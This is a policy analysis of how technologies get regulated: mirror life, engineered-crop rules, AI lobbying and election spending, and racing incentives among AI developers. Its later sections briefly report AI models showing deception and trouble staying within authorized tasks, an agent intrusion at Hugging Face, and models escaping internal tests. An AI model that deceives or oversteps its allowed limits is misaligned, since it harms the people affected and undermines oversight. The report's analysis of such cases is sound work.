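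The first American restriction with consequences is a footnote in the gain-of-function policy of July 2026, which counts the "creation of mirror organisms" among the outcomes that the government won't fund. Wain-Hobson calls this step excellent. It came 19 months after the warning, and if the ten-year estimate is right, the rule will be in place long before the danger arises.

Mirror life is a poor guide to what governments can achieve elsewhere, because restraint required little sacrifice. No company sells mirror bacteria, no country depends on them, and only a few laboratories aimed to create them. The scientists found the problem by reasoning from known biology, before any accident and while the technology was still, in Collingridge's terms, easy to change. They could be wrong about the danger, but the main loss would then be a line of basic research that scientists could later resume.

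Disagreement over the steps that come before a living mirror cell is harder to resolve. Some researchers want work to stop short of building a mirror ribosome, the machinery with which a cell makes proteins, because it would bring a mirror organism much closer. Others want to use one to manufacture drugs. The footnote mentions only organisms, so it doesn't address mirror ribosomes, and it leaves out private and foreign laboratories. Drug companies may have a commercial interest in the components by the time anyone tries to write a broader rule.

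### Engineered crops

With engineered crops, by contrast, companies want the rules to change faster, and many scientists who have no products to sell agree.

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, required its members to consider a separate agreement on the safe transfer of engineered organisms. They decided in 1995 to negotiate one. Talks in Cartagena, Colombia, broke down in February 1999 because six exporting countries objected: the United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, Chile and Uruguay. Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol in Montreal in January 2000, and it came into force in September 2003, after 50 countries had ratified it. By then farmers had been planting engineered crops on a large scale for seven years.

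The protocol covers trade across borders. Before the first shipment of a living engineered organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed, the importing country must receive information about it and give its consent. It may refuse even if the scientific evidence of harm is uncertain. Exporters feared that importing countries would use this freedom to protect their own farmers, and won a much lighter procedure for grain meant for food, animal feed or processing. Such grain makes up most of the trade.

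Their fear had some basis. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel found that the EU had unduly delayed approving engineered crops for several years. But in 2000, poorer importing countries often had no law on engineered seed, and the protocol gave them a right to ask questions before the seed arrived.

More than 170 countries have joined, but Uruguay is the only one of the six objectors that has ratified. The other five's absence matters less than it would for a rule on laboratories, because an importing country can enforce its own law at the border even if the exporter has not joined.

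#### Why Europe is loosening its rules

A 2001 EU directive requires a risk assessment and an approval for each engineered crop, and member states vote on each approval. European farmers grow only one such crop, an insect-resistant maize that the EU first approved in 1998. The directive exempts plants created by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals because that method has a long record of safe use, although it causes many random changes to the DNA.

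New genomic techniques such as CRISPR can make a single intended change, sometimes one that a breeder could have found by luck. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants edited this way fall under the full GMO directive. Researchers at dozens of European institutes protested that the law now treated the more precise method as more dangerous. More than 30 Nobel laureates later signed an open letter asking the European Parliament to relax the rules. Seed companies also wanted this and had an obvious commercial interest, but the scientific complaint doesn't depend on that interest.

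The European Commission proposed changing the rules in July 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in December 2025. Plants with no more than a set number of small genetic changes, which conventional breeding could also have produced, would be exempt from the risk assessment. Their seed would carry a label, but food made from them wouldn't. Plants with larger changes would stay under the old rules, as would those made to tolerate weedkillers or produce known insecticides.

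Organic farmers and environmental groups object that shoppers will no longer be able to tell what they are buying and that patents on edited plants could make small breeders dependent on large companies. The French food safety agency, ANSES, criticized the scientific basis of the proposed limit because the number of changes is a poor guide to risk, and one change can matter more than twenty. The Commission's defenders reply that the limit is meant to identify plants that could have arisen without gene editing, and that nobody demands a risk assessment for such plants when they come from ordinary breeding. This is a fair argument for treating the two kinds of plants alike. It doesn't show that ordinary breeding is always harmless, though it has rarely caused serious accidents.

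The new rules apply only two years after the regulation enters into force, so 2028 at the earliest, about ten years after the court's ruling. England, which left the EU's system with Brexit, was quicker. Its government introduced a bill on edited plants in May 2022, Parliament passed it in March 2023, and the detailed rules took effect in November 2025.

Those ten years weaken the case for adopting rules early and relying on legislators to repeal the bad ones. The old directive lasted because groups that benefited from it defended it and every alternative needed agreement among more than two dozen governments. An agency can't always change the rules alone, either. The US agriculture department exempted many edited plants from review in 2020, but a federal court struck down the rule in December 2024 because the department hadn't properly justified the exemptions.

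## How companies influence the rules

Europe's directive on engineered crops lasted partly because groups that benefited from it defended it. Companies that benefit from having no rule also try to keep it that way, and AI companies now spend a lot of money on this. Disclosure laws make much of the spending easy to count, but showing that it changed a rule is harder because donors and lobbyists often back politicians who already agree with them.

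### Advice that legislators need

Few legislators can judge for themselves whether a safety test is feasible or what a shutdown would break. The US Congress closed its own technology advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995, and companies now supply much of the missing knowledge. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that House Democrats created a commission on AI in December 2025 to build expertise "in partnership" with AI companies and others. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reported in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) that the White House appointed Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen to its AI advisory council.

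Legislators who don't take expert advice can write bad rules, like the 2004 smallpox law that DNA suppliers feared they would break by filling ordinary orders. But relying on companies risks regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the industry instead of the public. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how this could happen. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These are informed opinions, and the study didn't test whether companies had captured any particular rule.

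California's SB 53 mostly requires what leading developers already did. This doesn't necessarily show company influence, because academics led the working group that advised the legislature. Writing good existing practice into law also has some value, because it binds companies that would later like to drop the practice.

### Lobbying in Washington

US companies must regularly report what they spend lobbying the federal government. The table shows the totals in millions of dollars, some of them calculated from quarterly figures or growth rates.

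| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 24 | 26.3 | about 19 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 5.0 | about 6 |
| Anthropic | about 0.7 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | about 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Most of the 2025 totals come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, and Anthropic's comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Anthropic spent about 80% more on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Nvidia's 2026 figure, the least certain, comes from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which also puts the company's 2025 spending $1 million higher than Issue One does.

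These four companies account for a small part of the total. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That figure includes some fees for other subjects and leaves out what companies spend on their own staff. There is no equally clear figure for biotechnology. The pharmaceutical and health products industry spent roughly $380 million on federal lobbying in 2023, but much of that concerned drug prices and patents, and very little concerned gene editing or dangerous research.

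A company's lobbying total doesn't measure its opposition to safety rules. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lobbied on legal protection for competitors that share information with each other, and Anthropic lobbied on who should pay for the electricity that data centres use. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that companies also wanted a say in the rules for releasing new models, after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

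Critics of the industry have much less to spend. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, a reprint of an analysis by the research group OpenSecrets, says organizations concerned with AI governance typically spend a few hundred thousand dollars a year or less. Copyright owners are an exception. The Recording Industry Association of America, which often opposes AI companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025.

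#### Nvidia and chip sales to China

Nvidia is the clearest case of a company getting what it lobbied for. The US government had long barred it from selling its most advanced AI chips to China, which cost it an estimated $50 billion in sales, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In 2025 Nvidia spent nearly eight times as much on lobbying as the year before, and Huang, its chief executive, built a close relationship with President Trump. That December, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

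Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips made by Nvidia and AMD. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

The timing suggests that Huang's efforts mattered, but the $5 million in the disclosures may not have mattered much, because a chief executive who can speak directly to the president depends less on lobbyists. Trump also had his own reasons to agree. The government was to receive a quarter of the revenue, and some of his advisers believed that selling to Chinese companies would keep them dependent on American technology.

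The victory may not last, because Congress can take away this kind of favour even though an official can grant it without a vote there. Leaders of both parties in the House now support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

### Spending on elections

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two networks of these committees fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants a single national framework that would override state AI laws, while Public First wants stricter rules.

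| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Raised | $125 million in 2025 | $80 million |
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The last two rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which was published before every race was settled. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* gives the sums raised and reports that half of Public First's money came from Anthropic. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted its contribution to policy education, so the money may not have paid for campaign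 advertisements.

#### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the state legislator who led the effort to pass New York's RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's most prominent target. The group spent about $8 million to defeat him in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the House. On June 23, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, about 39% to 35%.

The industry's money may not explain Bores' defeat, since Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* points out that Lasher was always the favourite. The retiring congressman and the governor had both endorsed Lasher, and Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, gave at least $10 million to help him. The attacks may even have helped Bores. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) wrote that Bores was nowhere near the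 front of the field until Leading the Future chose him as its first target. Lasher said on the night he won that he wouldn't take his cues from AI companies.

Leading the Future also lost some support because of the victory. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, though he had given the same amount earlier in the year.

#### The midterms

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races, but many ran in safe seats. Most of those in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which summarizes a WIRED report. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that two committees supporting the AI industry spent that combined amount on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. Trump had won the state by 18 points in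 2024.

Public First's successes are no easier to interpret. It helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI Act. But 2026 was a very good year for Democrats, and both might have won without its help. The two networks were also spending little by the autumn. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept which found that they put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections.

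Helping to elect a candidate doesn't guarantee that candidate's support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he then publicly backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

A super PAC can still influence legislators by frightening them. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group that Leading the Future imitates, spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, and he lost. Other politicians could see what might happen if they opposed the industry. If a legislator decided not to sponsor a bill for that reason, a count of election wins and losses would not include it. But the threat is probably weaker now, because Brown won in Ohio in 2026 despite $64 million of spending against him, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

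Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that wants stricter AI rules, says in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that all of the money is on the side that wants no regulation. His claim doesn't match the totals for the two networks, since Public First spent more. It is closer to the truth for the richest donors. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans. These donors also care about taxes and cryptocurrency, among other things, so nobody can say how much of that money was about AI.

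### Moving the decision to another government

The campaign to have Congress override state AI laws resembles an earlier one over labels for genetically engineered food. In 2012, Californians voted on whether to require such labels. Monsanto and other companies spent about $45 million opposing the measure, roughly five times as much as its supporters spent. Support in one poll fell from 61% in September to 44% in late October, and the measure lost narrowly. This is better evidence that campaign spending sways voters than any of the 2026 races, because the same pollsters measured support before and after most of the advertising ran. Still, some voters would probably have changed their minds anyway as they learned the details.

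Vermont then passed its own labelling law, which took effect on July 1, 2016. Food companies had already turned to Congress, and on July 29 President Barack Obama signed a federal law that overrode Vermont's. The federal law let companies print a code for shoppers to scan instead of the information itself. Companies didn't have to comply until January 2022, five and a half years after Vermont's law took effect.

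The companies had a reasonable complaint. Vermont has fewer people than many cities, yet some manufacturers had started labelling food nationwide because separate packets for one state cost too much. The federal law also required labels in states that had never required them. But it replaced a rule that was already working with one that still had to be written. The first version of the FRONTIER Act risked doing the same to state AI laws.

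### Threatening to leave

In May 2023, while the European Parliament was working on the AI Act, Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. The threat was hard to believe, because leaving would have given OpenAI's competitors hundreds of millions of potential customers.

*Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also quietly argued to EU officials that general-purpose models like its own shouldn't automatically count as high-risk. The final law doesn't automatically classify them that way. This outcome can't be attributed to OpenAI alone, because Google and Microsoft had argued for the same thing, and France and Germany later resisted strict duties on general-purpose models, partly to protect their own AI start-ups.

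The German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina because too many Europeans rejected engineered crops. When it announced the move in January 2012, it said it would also stop developing such crops solely for the European market. The EU didn't propose looser rules for gene-edited crops until 2023.

BASF could move its research out of Europe and still sell chemicals there. An AI company could likewise train its models outside California, but it would still be subject to California law when selling to Californians. A threat to leave is therefore more believable when a law limits how a technology is developed than when it sets conditions on selling it. Legislators can weaken the threat by applying a rule to every model offered in their market, wherever the developer trained it.

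### Asking for more time

On July 3, 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The duties on general-purpose models were due to start within a month. A European Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

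The companies got part of what they wanted. They won a postponement, but it was shorter than two years, and the duties on general-purpose models began on time. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, calculated in 2025 that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions.

However, the campaign may not have been decisive. The EU would have had to deal with the late standards even without the companies' letters, and Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause. Lobbying probably had more effect on how much was postponed than on whether anything was, since the Commission could have delayed only the duties that depended on unfinished standards.

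Companies also have some control over when standards are ready. Their employees and consultants make up much of the committee that writes the European AI standards, because they have the expertise and employers who will pay for their time. There is no good evidence that they worked slowly on purpose. But when a duty can't start until a standard is finished, some committee members work for companies that save money while it is late. The EU could remove this incentive by writing simple default requirements that apply if the committee misses its deadline.

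### Does lobbying work?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the most thorough study of whether money helps lobbyists succeed, found that the side with more money was only slightly more likely to get its way. The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues took a random sample of 98 issues on which lobbyists were active in Washington and followed them for up to four years. Policy didn't change on about 60% of the issues.

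One reason is that rich organizations often oppose each other, as copyright owners and AI companies do. Another is that current policy reflects earlier contests. A wealthy industry that won them only has to keep things as they are, and most attempts at change fail for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time or attention. Comparing spending with outcomes can't reveal the power that an industry used before the study began.

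This advantage of the status quo matters a great deal for technologies that change quickly. Opponents of a federal AI law need to stop it only once, in a committee, on the floor of either house or on the president's desk. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, responded to the midterm results by pointing out that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Baumgartner's team covered a four-year period, and AI can advance so far in that time that an industry may win just by preventing policy change.

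The status quo can also work against companies. They asked Congress for a ten-year freeze on state AI laws and lost. Nvidia succeeded because it needed only a decision from the administration, not a new statute. A company's chances therefore seem to depend heavily on who has to act, which the spending totals don't show.

Lobbying may be worth the money for companies even if it rarely works. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), the economist Karam Kang estimated that lobbying spending had a real but very small effect on whether US energy bills passed. It still earned companies an average return of more than 130%, because the bills were worth so much to them. For Nvidia, $5 million is one ten-thousandth of the sales it was losing in China, so a tiny improvement in its chances could have paid for all its lobbyists.

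### The companies' case

Companies have some good arguments against differing state AI laws. A business that uses AI to screen job applicants or advise patients may face different duties in every state where it operates, and following the strictest state's rules doesn't always satisfy the others. In January 2026, a group of organizations asked Congress to override certain state AI laws temporarily while it develops a national framework. Their letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (Americans for Prosperity, 2026), argues, among other things, that fragmented rules threaten national security.

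Small businesses deserve the most sympathy. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65% of them worry about the litigation and compliance costs of conflicting state and local AI laws, but this doesn't show what the laws actually cost. The frontier laws in California and New York don't apply to small businesses that merely use AI.

The estimate of the benefits of a single standard in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) is less convincing. It is calculated in two steps. The first assumes that uniform rules would raise federal contractors' use of AI by 20%. Combined with CCIA's estimate that AI makes workers 15% more productive, this gives a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of professional services over ten years, or $39 billion.

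The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts with an estimate by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will make the US economy 1.5% larger by 2035. CCIA then assumes that the gain builds up over the decade and that the government collects 17.3% of it in taxes.

But Penn Wharton estimated the total effect of AI, and CCIA attributes all of it to the federal override of state laws. This assumes the economy would gain nothing from AI if state laws remained, which is hard to believe because Americans already use AI widely in states that regulate it. If state laws reduced the gain by a tenth, overriding them would raise about $56 billion in extra revenue over ten years. CCIA gives no evidence for that share or any other.

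The same economist had published a much smaller estimate six months earlier. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the benefit at up to $269 billion, based on different forecasts of AI's effect on productivity. It also wrongly credited the override with the whole effect.

Companies also argue that regulation would help China. In reply, the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* notes that China has far more national AI regulation than the United States and has been catching up regardless, and that the costs are trivial for companies worth trillions of dollars. This is persuasive for modest duties such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident, but it doesn't show that a long halt to training would be harmless. Chinese rules may also restrict different things from those American safety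 advocates want to restrict.

### Companies that want rules

AI companies often disagree about particular rules. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but Elon Musk supported it even though he owned xAI. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It has also supported tighter controls on chip sales to China, but Nvidia opposes them.

A company can gain from regulation in several ways. If it already does what a rule requires, the rule costs it little and forces competitors to catch up. This is one reason large DNA suppliers want compulsory screening. A rule with high fixed costs also protects large companies from smaller competitors. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year whatever a company's size. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay 1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million would pay 25%.

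Regulation can also reassure customers. In late 1986, Monsanto executives visited Vice President George H. W. Bush to ask the government to regulate engineered crops, because they expected the public to trust the products more if officials had checked them. The *New York Times* reported the visit in 2001. Monsanto wanted rules it could meet, and it later helped pay for the campaign against labels in California.

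David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. The charge fits SB 53 poorly because the law mainly burdens Anthropic and its largest rivals and mostly spares start-ups. Anthropic may still benefit if customers see it as the responsible choice. A company's motives for supporting a rule matter less than who has to comply with it and whether it would reduce the danger. Legislators can judge both without knowing the company's motives.

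Companies can also offer promises in place of a law. On September 29, 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Infobae reports that Trump called the agreement morally binding. It took effect much sooner than a statute could have, and it may lead to useful audits. But a company can abandon it without paying a fine, and legislators who oppose a law can now argue that the problem is already being handled. The new Congress could test the companies' commitment by asking them to support mandatory audits in the next version of the FRONTIER Act.

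## Why competing companies and countries hesitate to slow down

The White House accord commits six companies to controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In a July 2026 statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, senior employees of several leading AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A company that believes the whole industry is moving too fast can still lose by slowing down alone. This is a collective-action problem, and governments face it too.

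### A race between two companies

Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to slow down or race. The table gives invented profits in billions of dollars a year.

| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows down** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 14 |
| **Company A races** | A earns 14, B earns 2 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

Competitors A and B face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each earns more by racing whatever the other does. Racing earns 14 instead of 10 if the other slows down, and 5 instead of 2 if the other races. So both race and earn 5, although each would have earned 10 if both had slowed down.

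A penalty of $5 billion a year for racing would make slowing down the better choice for A, whatever the other company does. A would earn $9 billion by racing against a company that slows down, and nothing by racing against one that races. But companies also consider their chances of getting caught, so if inspectors catch only half of those that race, the penalty has to be more than $8 billion.

Reliable verification can deter cheating even without a penalty. Suppose the companies agree to slow down for five years. A company that keeps the agreement earns 50 in total, and one that cheats unnoticed earns 70. If the other company notices after a year and starts racing too, the cheater earns 14 in the first year and 5 in each of the other four, or 34. With these numbers, cheating earns more than keeping the agreement only if it stays hidden for nearly three years. The calculation changes if a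 one-year lead gives a company a permanent advantage, because the discovery then comes too late.

Liability would make a company pay for the harm it does. If racing has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs other people $60 billion, the company's expected bill is $6 billion, which is enough to make slowing down the better choice. But a company can't pay more than it has. If it would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, its expected bill is only $2 billion, and racing is more profitable again. Liability therefore works worst for the largest disasters, unless companies have to carry insurance.

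The table also leaves out the danger to the companies themselves. If both racing made a catastrophe so likely that each could expect to earn only 1, a company whose rival was racing would do better to slow down and earn 2. Each would then want the other to slow down.

### How more competitors and more information affect the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the project has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of ending in disaster.

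Unlike a single cautious developer, the teams also dislike losing. Armstrong and colleagues call this dislike enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, every team chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is the enmity between them, and µ is the highest capability a team can have. More teams or more enmity reduces safety, but a higher µ increases it because skipping precautions then has less effect on who wins.

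The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, so ability can add twice as much to a score as dropping all precautions.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that sees a competitor close behind. But when ability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's ability than only their own. Adding teams can also lower the risk if ability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own ability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

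The model's numbers aren't forecasts, because it assumes a single winner. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had roughly equal AI systems, and a company that fell a month behind could still sell access to its system. The finding about information is useful for designing inspections. It concerns knowledge of competitors' abilities, which public benchmarks already provide, and the model doesn't include inspectors who check precautions. An inspector could confirm that a company is keeping its safety promises without revealing how close it is to its next breakthrough.

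### What companies have done under pressure

Before 2026, the main voluntary restraints were if-then commitments, in which a company promises to add specified safeguards or stop if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared them to a rough first version of a product, released early and then improved. He expected frequent revisions and thought this approach was the best hope of developing workable safeguards fast enough.

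Anthropic made a more worrying revision in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its policy still calls for more safeguards as models become more capable, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and the flexibility that Karnofsky valued also let Anthropic withdraw that promise. The decision matches the two-company example, though competition may not have been the only reason.

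Anthropic's finances show how much it could lose by falling behind. Based on a securities filing, Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in three months and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic can use the same computers to serve customers with existing models, so slower development wouldn't waste all of that money. But it needs rapid growth to pay for its commitments, and customers may leave if a competitor's model is much better.

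OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company can hold back a model despite competition. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had cancelled the model's planned October release. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

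OpenAI gave up an important release even though no law required it to. The sacrifice was limited, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An unreliable agent is also a bad product, and OpenAI had an especially strong reason to avoid another scandal after the one involving Hugging Face. The two-company table therefore understates companies' private reasons to be careful. Those reasons are weaker for dangers that customers wouldn't notice or that mostly affect other people.

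#### How large a fine would have to be

Fines are supposed to give companies a reason to slow down. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to about $185 million a day, so the maximum fine would be about 11% of its daily revenue.

If officials ordered Anthropic to shut down everything, paying the fine could cost much less than obeying. An order that affected less than about 11% of its revenue would be cheaper to obey, not counting any costs the company saved by doing so. The fine alone may therefore be a weak deterrent against defying the broadest orders.

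It doesn't show that Anthropic would defy an emergency order. Despite its revenue, the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, about $6 million a day, and the fine would more than quadruple that loss. A court could also order the company to comply, and customers might not trust a supplier that ignored an emergency order. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models within hours even though it disagreed with the government.

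### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called for companies to slow down together. His first reason, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face intrusion, which convinced him that more capable agents with similar faults could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

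Amodei proposes three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei doesn't want to halt training. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

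In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in AI development. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from such weak ones. His argument is reasonable, but it also illustrates Collingridge's dilemma. More than three years after the letter, companies still had only voluntary limits on their pace.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed that development should slow down. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors but didn't want a handful of companies to control the technology. But Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India. Keeping them from the public would do little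 about models that escape during internal tests.

Jensen Huang gave the opposite advice: "Run as fast as you can." Antena 3's *Război între Anthropic și Nvidia pe tema AI* reports that he said companies should simply wait to launch products until they are sure the products are safe, and that no new rules are needed. Nvidia sells the chips that a race requires, but his argument still deserves an answer. Waiting to launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, protects customers, but it wouldn't have protected Hugging Face from an internal test.

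Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Sacks called the proposal a pretext for a cartel. According to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026), Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supports independent evaluations but opposes limits that the leading companies negotiate among themselves. Dorsey is right to separate the two, because a limit on progress would protect whoever is ahead when it starts. Exempting start-ups wouldn't entirely solve this, since a growing challenger would eventually reach the limit. An independent regulator should therefore set any limit.

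The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, has partly funded METR, and that Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. These connections strengthen the case for letting officials assign evaluators, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

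Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. His answer to the racing problem is a "race to the top", in which a company competes on safety and others copy it to attract staff and customers. He admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is a bad trade-off if the leading company's safety standard is still inadequate.

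Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, according to a post by Amodei quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). In his second essay, he also asks for a law that requires testing and sets speed limits on AI that improves itself. A law would bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement.

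### Whether antitrust law gets in the way

CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes Amodei asking the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a plain restriction of output, like an agreement between factories to produce less. Such agreements are illegal whatever their purpose, so the companies probably couldn't defend theirs by arguing that it made AI safer.

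Sharing information about dangers is much less risky. In 2014, US antitrust agencies said companies could usually exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former officials doubt AI companies need an exemption for similar safety work. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

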